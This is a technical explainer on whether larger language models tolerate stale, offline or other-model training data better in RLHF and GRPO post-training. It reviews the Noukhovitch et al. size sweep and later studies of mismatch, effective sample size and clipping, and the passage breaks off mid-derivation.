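# How larger language models tolerate off-policy training data

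## What counts as off-policy data, and how is tolerance measured?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Some post-training text comes fresh from the model itself, and the rest comes from older versions of the model, previously collected datasets or other models. Training on text from these other sources is often cheaper than training on fresh samples, but it often works less well. Some experiments find that larger models lose less performance when trained on it, while others find no effect of size. Whether size has an effect matters because developers usually test a training recipe on small models before they pay for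 a large run.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In language model training, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Data is on-policy if the responses were sampled from the current version of the policy, and off-policy if they were sampled from any other distribution.

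### How post-training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning is the closest to pretraining, because it raises the probability of good answers to prompts token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it as the first step in turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts and answers that human labellers had written.

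People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their second step, Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer changed to give a single number, the reward. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the third step, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

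Some tasks can be scored without a model of human preferences. For mathematics problems and exact instructions, *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of openly documented post-training recipes, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response and gives a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

Both forms of reinforcement learning usually carry a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

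$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $R$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data.

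### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several training steps on one batch of samples instead of discarding the batch after a single step. The first step changes the policy, so every later step uses samples from a slightly older version. The version that generated the samples is the behaviour policy, $\mu$. Their method, PPO, compares the two through the importance ratio, which for token $t$ of a response is

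$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A ratio of 1.02 means that the current policy gives the token 2% more probability than the behaviour policy did. PPO then maximizes, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better things turned out than expected. A second network, the value model, supplies the expectation. Suppose the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the response turned out well. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks: as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, clipping limits the incentive to move and puts no bound on the ratio or the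 KL divergence itself. It still helps a great deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Their networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the result has no bearing on model size, but it shows how badly unrestrained reuse of old samples can go.

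GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper's run with a 7-billion-parameter model), and the group's average reward replaces the value model's estimate of the expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives the same advantage. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO also adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Most current systems with checkable rewards use GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

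DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized objective above and worked out which reward function would make a given policy optimal. The answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards, which leaves a loss on pairs of responses, $y_w$ the better and $y_l$ the worse:

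$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at the response $y$, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Both ratios in this loss compare the policy with the reference model, not with whatever wrote the responses, so DPO makes no correction for off-policy data. Online DPO applies the same loss to pairs that the policy writes during training and a reward model ranks.

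### Stale, offline and other-model samples

Stale samples come from an earlier version of the policy itself. Staleness, or lag, is the number of updates the policy has made since that version. It results mostly from efforts to keep hardware busy. A model writes one token at a time, and a few very long responses can hold up a whole batch. *Laminar* (2025) reports that generation takes up to 83.1% of total running time in reasoning tasks. If training waits for generation and generation then waits for new weights, processors sit idle. *ReFlow* (2026) reports idle time of up to 60% of each iteration for a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. To reduce this waiting, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the two in parallel on separate GPUs in *Asynchronous RLHF*, which means the trainer works on samples from weights it has already replaced. The Tulu 3 team, whose system scaled to 405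 billion parameters, kept the delay constant by always training on the second most recent batch.

Staleness can also arise without parallel running. If a developer generates one large batch, splits it into eight parts and makes one update on each, the data is on-policy for the first update and seven updates behind by the last. In parallel systems, a single long response may span several versions of the policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) averages the lag over tokens in this case. If version 10 wrote half of a response, version 12 wrote the other half, and the trainer uses it at version 15, the average lag is 4. One unit of that lag built up while the response was being written, and three while it waited in a queue.

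Offline data is a dataset that developers fix before training and do not refresh from the policy. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats "off-policy" as the umbrella term and "offline" as the case with no further data collection. Developers collect human preferences once and reuse them because new judgments take time and money. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators compared pairs of answers at an estimated 10 to 70 US cents a pair, producing 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. The DeepSeekMath run used 1,024 responses in each training batch. At the Skywork pace, collecting one human comparison for each response would take a third to half of a week, and the next batch would have to wait for the labels. Even Ouyang and colleagues, who had their own labellers, took most of their comparisons from the earlier supervised models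 and only some from the policies trained with PPO.

An offline dataset also becomes more off-policy as training changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers from the starting model and on correct answers from the current policy. Both methods performed about equally well early in training, when the policy still resembled the starting model, but using answers from the current policy worked clearly better later.

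Other-model samples are training text that a different model wrote. Developers use them for their quality. In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer the prompts and then trains a smaller model on the answers, which can include solutions that the smaller model would rarely or never find by itself.

The categories overlap. *LIONs* (2024) notes that public preference datasets differ in which models wrote the responses, so an offline dataset is often an other-model dataset too. Some developers mix sources on purpose. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of about 700,000 conversations for which the developers sampled five responses each from their own fine-tuned model, added the reference responses that came with the data, and had a jury of language models pick the best and the worst. In a tie they preferred their own model's response, to keep the mismatch small. An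 experiment that compares "offline" with "online" training on such data may therefore change both who wrote the text and how fresh it is.

### How small differences compound

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its importance ratio is the product of its token ratios. If the current policy gives each of 100 tokens 2% more probability than the behaviour policy did, the ratio for the response is $1.02^{100}$, or about 7.2. For 1,000 tokens, it is roughly 400 million. This is close to a worst case, because real ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Cancellation slows the growth but doesn't stop it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if token ratios vary independently, the variance of the logarithm of their product grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

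Weighting each response by its full ratio corrects the mismatch exactly, but a few responses with very large ratios can dominate an update. PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. This makes updates steadier but doesn't account for the fact that the current policy might never have reached that point in the text. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) justifies the shortcut as an approximation that replaces the product of the token ratios with one plus the sum of their deviations from 1. The approximation is accurate only while the two policies stay close. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.002, it gives 1.20 and the true product is 1.22. If each ratio is 1.02, it gives 3 and the true product is 7.2.

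Zheng and colleagues also point out that the ratio can differ from 1 even when the data isn't stale. Developers usually generate text with one software engine and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, so data called on-policy is often only approximately on-policy.

### Four measures of tolerance

Comparing how well models tolerate off-policy data requires a measure of the damage, and at least four are available. Points lost is the on-policy score minus the off-policy score. Percentage lost is that difference divided by the on-policy score. The share of the training gain kept is the off-policy improvement over the starting score, divided by the on-policy improvement. The fourth measure, for stale samples, is the largest lag at which training avoids collapse, an abrupt and severe fall in reward.

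These measures can disagree about which model is the more tolerant. Take two invented models, scored out of 100:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 20 | 70 |
| Score after on-policy training | 40 | 80 |
| Score after training on stale samples | 35 | 76 |
| Points lost | 5 | 4 |
| Percentage lost | 12.5% | 5% |
| Share of the gain kept | 75% | 60% |

The large model looks more tolerant when tolerance is measured in points or as a percentage, but less tolerant when it is measured as a share of the model's gain. The fourth measure can't be calculated from these scores because it requires a series of runs at increasing lags.

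Percentage lost is the most misleading of the four when models start from different levels. If the large model had ended at 70, it would have gained nothing from stale training, yet its percentage loss would have been 12.5%, the same as that of a small model that kept three quarters of its gain. Larger models usually start higher, so the measure overstates their tolerance. The share of the gain kept is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how much of the benefit of training survives. However, it is sensitive to noise. One extra point on the stale score would move the large model from 60% to 70% and the small one only from 75% to 80%. A comparison is safest when it gives the starting, on-policy and off-policy scores, so that readers can work out all three figures.

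Measured tolerance also depends on when in training it is measured. Li and colleagues found that larger lags slowed the early part of training in an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the gap in the DeepSeekMath comparison opened only late. Stopping both experiments at the same early step would overstate the effect in the first and miss it in the second. Some studies don't use a score of this kind. In an early size sweep (the same experiment run on models of several sizes), Noukhovitch and colleagues judged tolerance by how tightly runs with different amounts of staleness clustered on a plot of quality against KL divergence.

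Lag is an imperfect measure of how off-policy data is, because it counts updates rather than how far the policy has moved. Tulu 3 used a low learning rate, which means small steps, to train its 70-billion-parameter model, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 for the whole run. In such a run, a sample that is one update old is hardly off-policy. Developers often use smaller steps for larger models. When they do, the same lag means less mismatch in the larger model, so some of its apparent tolerance may come from the step size.

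## Where does the claim that larger policies cope better with stale samples come from?

The claim dates from October 2024, when Noukhovitch and colleagues released their study of running generation and training in parallel. They wanted to know how much staleness they could accept in exchange for faster training. They wrote in their abstract for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, that "robustness increases with the scale of the policy model". They had already drawn this conclusion in an earlier version, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*. The evidence is a single plot of 21 training runs on one task.

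### The summarization task

The task is to write short summaries of Reddit posts, a common test for RLHF. The policies are Pythia models, a family of open language models in many sizes. Each policy starts from a version fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

Noukhovitch and colleagues judged the summaries with a large reward model instead of people. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) had trained it for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's earlier work on the same task. Noukhovitch and colleagues give the model's size as 6.7 billion parameters, although the file names in their released collection suggest a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

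Before training, this "gold" model relabels the dataset of summary pairs, and a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from the new labels. After training, the gold model scores the results. Because the policy is trained only on the proxy's scores, the setup can reveal overoptimization, the point beyond which more training on the proxy lowers the gold model's scores. Those scores stand in for true quality, but they are only a rough guide to human taste. Huang and colleagues found that their 6.9-billion-parameter reward models matched human choices on about 69% of validation pairs.

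Each run yields two numbers, a win rate and an estimate of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The win rate is the share of the policy's summaries that the gold model scores above the human-written ones. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the estimate KL, but they measure perplexity, which is low when the starting model gives the policy's summaries a high probability. Perplexity is only a rough substitute for KL, because a policy that produces only a few very likely summaries can have a low perplexity even though its distribution has changed a great deal.

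### Staleness slowed PPO down

To control staleness, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate $N$ mini-batches of 512 summaries at once and then made one update on each in turn. The average lag is therefore $(N-1)/2$ updates. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64 and kept each run at 256 updates, or about 130,000 summaries.

At the upper end of this range, $N = 64$, the policy generates data only four times in the whole run, so the first quarter of training uses only summaries from the starting model. The average lag is 31.5 updates, compared with half an update at $N = 2$.

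They began with PPO and a 410-million-parameter policy. The win rate was highest with fresh data and fell roughly logarithmically as $N$ rose, so $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. They then plotted win rate against KL over the course of training, and the runs for all values of $N$ lay on about the same curve. At a given distance from the starting model, a policy trained on stale summaries was about as good as one trained on fresh summaries, but it had taken more updates to get there. OpenAI had seen a similar slowdown when it trained agents to play the video game Dota 2.

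If staleness mainly slows PPO down, a stale run that ends with a low win rate may have needed more updates rather than suffered lasting harm to its policy. Every run stopped after 256 updates, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the stale runs would have caught up.

### Online DPO tolerated staleness best

Noukhovitch and colleagues next compared PPO with three other methods, mainly at values of $N$ from 1 to 16. Two of these were online DPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO generates several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own reward. If there are two responses, with rewards of 3 and 1, their advantages are +2 and −2.

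Ordinary RLOO has no importance ratio, so it doesn't correct for stale data. A version with the same gradient fell to zero performance at $N = 16$. Adding the importance ratio and PPO's clipping fixed this, and the paper uses the corrected version for a fair comparison.

With fresh data, the three methods performed similarly. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, reproduce the original study's win rates for the 410-million-parameter policy: 86% for PPO, 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO. As $N$ grew and the data became staler, PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance. At $N = 4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate than either, at a lower KL. At $N = 64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

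One possible reason is that online DPO learns from two responses to each prompt. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues added a fourth method, best-of-2 fine-tuning, which also generates two responses but trains the policy to imitate the better one. This method did not tolerate stale samples well either. They concluded that online DPO's advantage may come from its contrastive loss, which both raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one.

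The experiment counts against the idea that a second response is enough by itself. It is weaker evidence for the contrastive explanation, because RLOO may be contrastive too. The main text describes RLOO as using one response per prompt, but the appendix sets the number to two, and leaving one out requires at least two. With two responses, RLOO also raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, yet it coped with stale samples much less well than DPO. Some other feature of DPO may explain the difference. For example, DPO uses only the order of the two rewards, not the size of the gap, and its loss compares the policy with the fixed starting model instead of the behaviour policy.

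### The size sweep

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the effect of model size using online DPO, the method they had found most tolerant of off-policy data. They trained policies with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, each at seven values of $N$ from 1 to 64, and kept the proxy reward model at 410 million parameters. For each of the 21 runs, they plotted the final win rate against the final KL.

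The points for the smallest policy were widely spread, and two of them, at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, lay far from the best combinations of win rate and KL. As the policy grew, more of the stale runs came close to the best result. Even the worst result for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, at $N = 64$, was close to its best. Noukhovitch and colleagues interpreted this tighter clustering as greater robustness to stale samples.

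Noukhovitch and colleagues then kept the policy at 410 million parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model instead, using 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. With larger reward models, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL, which means less overoptimization. The final points moved closer together in KL but not in win rate. At $N = 64$, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. They concluded that only increasing the size of the policy improves tolerance of off-policy data.

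The second sweep is a useful control because it tests whether any increase in scale makes training more tolerant of stale samples. A larger reward model scores summaries more accurately, but it doesn't make old summaries more like what the policy would write now.

### Runs with a lag of one update

Noukhovitch and colleagues also did larger, more practical runs in which generation and training actually ran in parallel, with a constant lag of one update. On the summarization task, they tested all three policy sizes this way, this time with a reward model as large as the policy. At every size the result matched that of fully on-policy training, and the 2.8-billion-parameter run was 25% faster.

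They then trained LLaMA 3.1 8B as a general chatbot and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with human-written ones. They also trained Rho 1B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on grade-school word problems and measured the share it solved.

| Model and method | Before reinforcement learning | On-policy | Lag of one update | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, online DPO | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 100% |
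| LLaMA 3.1 8B, PPO | 31.8% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 98% |
| Rho 1B, online DPO | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 103% |

These runs are good evidence that a lag of one update does little or no harm. They do not test whether size matters, because there was almost no loss for a larger model to reduce. A constant lag of one is also mild compared with the sweep, where the average lag is already 1.5 at $N = 4$. Even at 410 million parameters, PPO had shown almost no loss between $N = 1$ and $N = 2$. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter chatbot with the 1-billion-parameter mathematics model would not isolate the effect of size either, because the tasks and learning rates differ. The chatbot's learning rate was about a quarter of the one used for Rho, so a lag of one meant a smaller mismatch.

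In another experiment at the three Pythia sizes, Noukhovitch and colleagues made one, two or three updates on each mini-batch. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the extra updates raised the win rate for a given number of samples. But at all three sizes, the policy drifted further from its starting point to reach the same win rate when it was given extra updates.

### How much weight can the sweep bear?

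The sweep's main weakness is that it appears to contain only one run for each combination of policy size and $N$. The appendix reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, and the plot has no error bars. Chance could therefore explain at least part of the pattern in the outliers, which do not follow the order that staleness would predict. For the smallest policy, the two points far from the best results were at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, although the data at $N = 64$ was much staler.

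Small models can go wrong by chance on this task. Huang and colleagues, whose settings the study largely follows, used PPO to train policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds for each. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimized badly. They earned high rewards by producing summaries with the words run together, and GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Those runs were almost eight times as long as the ones in the sweep and used a different method, so the same failure may be less likely in the sweep. Still, if small policies vary more from seed to seed, their points will be more scattered than those of large policies even if staleness affects both equally. Running several seeds at $N = 1$ for each size would show how much of the scatter is unrelated to staleness.

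The learning rate is less of a concern. The appendix lists a single value, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, with exceptions for particular methods but none for particular sizes. Huang and colleagues had also used this rate at every size without tuning it. If the sweep did the same, the larger policies did not benefit from a lower learning rate, which rules out one of the simplest alternative explanations. The policies may still have moved different distances with each update, and one rate may suit some sizes better than others. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the mismatch depends on the learning rate as well as the lag, using Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

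Tolerance is hard to judge from a cluster of points. The study describes the clusters in words and doesn't tabulate the final scores, so readers can't calculate how far the score fell or what share of the gain remained at each size. The larger policies also had higher win rates before reinforcement learning, with 25.4% at 410 million parameters, 26.8% at 1 billion and 35.2% at 2.8 billion.

A higher win rate can make a cluster look tighter, because the scale ends at 100%. If stale data halved a policy's odds of winning, a policy with a win rate of 70% would fall to 54%, a loss of 16 points, but one with a win rate of 90% would fall only to 82%, a loss of 8. With fresh data the smallest policy already reached about 85%, so the larger ones were probably in this compressed part of the scale. Speed could have a similar effect, since a policy that learns the task sooner has more time to finish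 learning it even with stale data.

The sweep also covers a narrow range of conditions. The largest policy has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and all three are small by current standards. They come from one model family, which avoids confounding size with differences between families but leaves open whether other families behave the same way. The sweep uses only online DPO, which was already the most tolerant method, so it doesn't directly test whether size helps PPO or RLOO.

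Summarization may also be an easy case. The policy writes at most 128 tokens, so small differences in token probabilities have little room to compound. Bartoldson and colleagues found mathematics more sensitive to off-policy data than summarization, although they used Rho 1B for mathematics and Pythia models for summarization. A model that tolerates an average lag of 31.5 on short summaries might tolerate much less on long chains of reasoning.

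### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody appears to have repeated the size sweep. Bartoldson and colleagues came closest. They used the same task, fine-tuned Pythia models and measure of success, but took their online DPO results from the original study instead of rerunning the method. Their own method uses trajectory balance, an objective designed to work with samples from almost any source, and they reported better combinations of win rate and KL than online DPO had achieved.

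They trained policies of several sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but traced the trade-off between win rate and KL by changing the length of training, the number of processors generating text and the strength of the KL penalty. They varied the freshness of the summarization data separately only at 410 million parameters, setting the probability of choosing a sample from the newest batch to 40%, 50% or 60%. The remaining samples could come from any point in training. The win rates were 67%, 82% and 80%, respectively. The sharp drop at 40% suggests that a small policy needs a good supply of recent data, but three runs are too few to locate a threshold, and the test included no larger policy for comparison.

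Later papers use the same design but do not compare model sizes. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) applies it to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, with $N$ at 4, 8 and 16, and reports that average accuracy fell as $N$ rose for every algorithm tested. *VESPO* (2026) raises $N$ to 64 on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and GRPO still lost accuracy. Both tests show that staleness can hurt models much larger than those in the original sweep, but neither shows whether a smaller model would have lost more.

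*RLAX* (2025), which describes a large training system, mentions that high staleness slowed learning in a 3-billion-parameter model. This may not support the original claim, because the model was trained on only 10 samples and the slowdown may have had nothing to do with its size. *GAC* (2026) reports experiments on several model sizes, in which stale samples lowered GRPO's accuracy on reasoning tasks across the range.

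## How do stale samples damage a training run?

Whether larger models should tolerate stale samples better depends on how those samples damage training. With each update, the policy moves further from the policy that generated the samples, the importance ratios spread out, and eventually a few responses dominate the update. Clipping limits this but discards much of the useful signal, and loosening it lets harmful updates through.

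### The policy moves away from its samples

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured how the model being trained diverges from the sampler, the copy that writes the responses. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 updates. The logarithm of a response's importance ratio moved away from zero by about 0.7 per update. At that rate, ten updates change the probability of a typical response by a factor of about 1,100.

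They also ran the sampler at a lower numerical precision, which makes its probabilities differ from the trainer's even when the weights are the same. This precision gap stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. The staleness gap grows because the trainer's own updates cause it. Stale samples bias an update, the biased update moves the policy, and the next update then uses samples that match the policy even less closely. Copying the new weights to the sampler resets the staleness gap to zero.

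A modest lag can be enough to destabilize training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compared configured lags of 1 and 8 with the same model, data and optimizer. In the run with a lag of 8, the mismatch grew and the evaluation score collapsed.

### A few samples come to dominate

Effective sample size measures how many responses really contribute to an update that weights them by their importance ratios. For a batch with weights $w_i$, it is

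$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If eight responses all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 8. If one weight rises to 20, the effective sample size falls to 1.8, so the update is about as noisy as one based on two fresh responses.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the effective sample size decays exponentially with the KL divergence between the current and behaviour policies. On average, it is at most a fraction $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ of the batch. A divergence of 0.003 per token adds up to 3 over 1,000 tokens, which limits the average effective sample size to 5% of the batch.

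Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that effective sample size reliably fell before training collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a lag of up to 10 updates. Their baseline weighted each response by its importance ratio, capped at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence between the two policies shot up, and reward and accuracy fell sharply.

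To limit the damage from stale samples, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, in proportion to its square root. To reduce noise further, it also changes the baseline subtracted from the reward. With a lag of up to 10, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.0% for fully on-policy training, and used 31% fewer GPU hours. Training remained stable with a lag of up to 128.

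Response length also mattered. In a task with several rounds of tool use and responses of up to about 12,000 tokens, the capped baseline collapsed at a lag of only 2. Even without lag, small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer reduced the effective sample size to 55% of the batch.

A low effective sample size is a warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee collapse. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the baseline became more stable at a similar effective sample size, though it learned more slowly and less well. Staleness also isn't always the cause of a drop in effective sample size. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, saw the effective sample size drop and the reward go to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on samples 32 updates old. The cause was a flaw in the data queue, which had fed the same 48 responses to the trainer for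 the first 33 updates. With a new batch for every update and the same lag, the model learned steadily.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence of events in Qwen2-1.5B as in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show the effect of model size. The smaller model trained on easier problems, with a maximum lag of 12 instead of 10 and 64 responses per batch instead of 512. It also ran on older GPUs, chosen because they produce larger numerical differences between sampler and trainer. The paper states that importance ratios become more spread out as models grow, which would make larger models less tolerant of stale samples, but it presents no data on this.

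In a closer comparison by Li, Zhou and Lan, the larger model fared worse. They measured how far each model had diverged from one trained on-policy, as a multiple of the difference between two independent on-policy runs. With capped importance weights, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had diverged by 1.2 times that difference after 20 updates and 4.5 times after 40. The 1.7-billion-parameter model began to diverge at update 11, when its effective sample size fell below half the batch, and reached 152 times that difference by update 30.

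Each update moved the larger model further, even though the learning rate was the same. This may be because the optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent, where the size of a step depends directly on the size of the gradient. Most language model training uses Adam or AdamW, which largely remove this dependence.

### The clipping dilemma

PPO and GRPO clip each token's importance ratio to avoid extreme updates. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how well this works when samples are very stale. They generated enough responses for 1,024 updates, trained the policy on all of them, and only then generated more, so the average lag was about 512 updates.

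With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing to the update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first, but then training collapsed. The fast early learning shows that the stale responses still contained useful information.

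They traced the collapse to responses with a negative advantage, meaning they scored worse than the others in their group. Training lowers the probability of such responses, and clipping with a lower limit of 0 never stops this. In the runs that collapsed, some tokens in these responses became less than one ten-thousandth as likely as they were under the behaviour policy.

The tokens with extreme ratios triggered the collapse but did little of the damage themselves. Removing only those tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did, even though the later tokens had much less extreme ratios.

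GRPO weights each token separately, so it ignores how unlikely the current policy is to produce the text before that token. Suppose the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the current policy gives it 0.00002. GRPO multiplies the token's gradient by its importance ratio, so this token hardly affects the update. But the next token may have a ratio close to 1, in which case GRPO applies almost the full update to it, even though the current policy would almost never reach that point in the text.

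Tian and colleagues therefore dropped every negative-advantage response with any token below the threshold. This removed 0.2% to 4% of all tokens on average, depending on the model. Combined with the wider clipping range, dropping these responses raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.8% to 48.0% at the same staleness. Ordinary GRPO with new samples every four updates had reached 47.3%.

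Their results include two sizes from one family, and the larger model again did worse. The table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks.

| Method and updates per batch of samples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, 4 | 29.5% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO, 1,024 | 25.5% | 41.2% |
| Modified GRPO, 1,024 | 29.7% | 48.2% |

With ordinary GRPO, the extra staleness lowered the smaller model's score by 4.0 points (14%) and the larger model's by 9.1 points (18%). The modified method recovered all of the loss at 1.7 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. These results cover only one pair of models. The results table omits the variation between seeds and the scores before training, which are needed to calculate what share of its gain each model kept. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of the run, so it may not reflect a late decline.

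Discarding every response with an extreme ratio can leave a model almost nothing to learn from. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, doing so removed nearly every response. Capping the weights at 8 delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking rule they tried, but didn't reliably prevent it.

In some experiments, clipping isn't active. Pan found that under a common setting, verl, a widely used training library, calculates the importance ratio from probabilities that the trainer recomputes just before the update, not those recorded by the sampler. With one update per batch, every ratio is then exactly 1, however stale the data. When the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy on grade-school mathematics and then fell below 30% in all three seeds. With capped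 importance weights based on the sampler's probabilities, it finished at 76% to 79%. A comparison of model sizes that used the faulty setting would measure how well models tolerate uncorrected stale data, not how well they tolerate it under GRPO as usually described.

### A bound on the bias

The effect of a given lag depends on how far each update moves the policy. Song and colleagues worked out this relationship for GRPO when the sampler receives new weights every $S$ updates. In this setup, the lag rises from 0 to $S-1$, then drops back to 0, and averages $(S-1)/2$.

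Let $\theta$ stand for the current weights and $\phi$ for the weights that wrote the samples. Write $H(\theta,\phi)$ for the average GRPO gradient at $\theta$ on samples from $\phi$. Fresh samples would give $H(\theta,\theta)$, so the bias due to staleness is

$$\delta = H(\theta,\phi) - H(\theta,\theta)$$

The difference arises because GRPO calculates its importance ratios relative to $\phi$ instead of $\theta$, and because the samples come from a different distribution. Song and colleagues assume that the change in the ratios alters the average gradient by at most $L\,\|\theta-\phi\|$, where $L$ is a constant and $\|\theta-\phi\|$ is the distance between the two sets of weights.

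For the change in the samples, they assume that no single gradient is larger than $\Gamma$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the effect to $\Gamma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the two sample distributions. If this divergence is at most $C_\pi\|\theta-\phi\|^2$, adding the two effects gives

$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \big(L + \Gamma\sqrt{2C_\pi}\big)\,\|\theta-\phi\|$$

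The distance between the weights is the sum of all updates since the sampler last received new ones. Each update is the learning rate $\eta$ times a step from the optimizer. If no step is larger than $U$, then at update $t$ with a lag of $k$,

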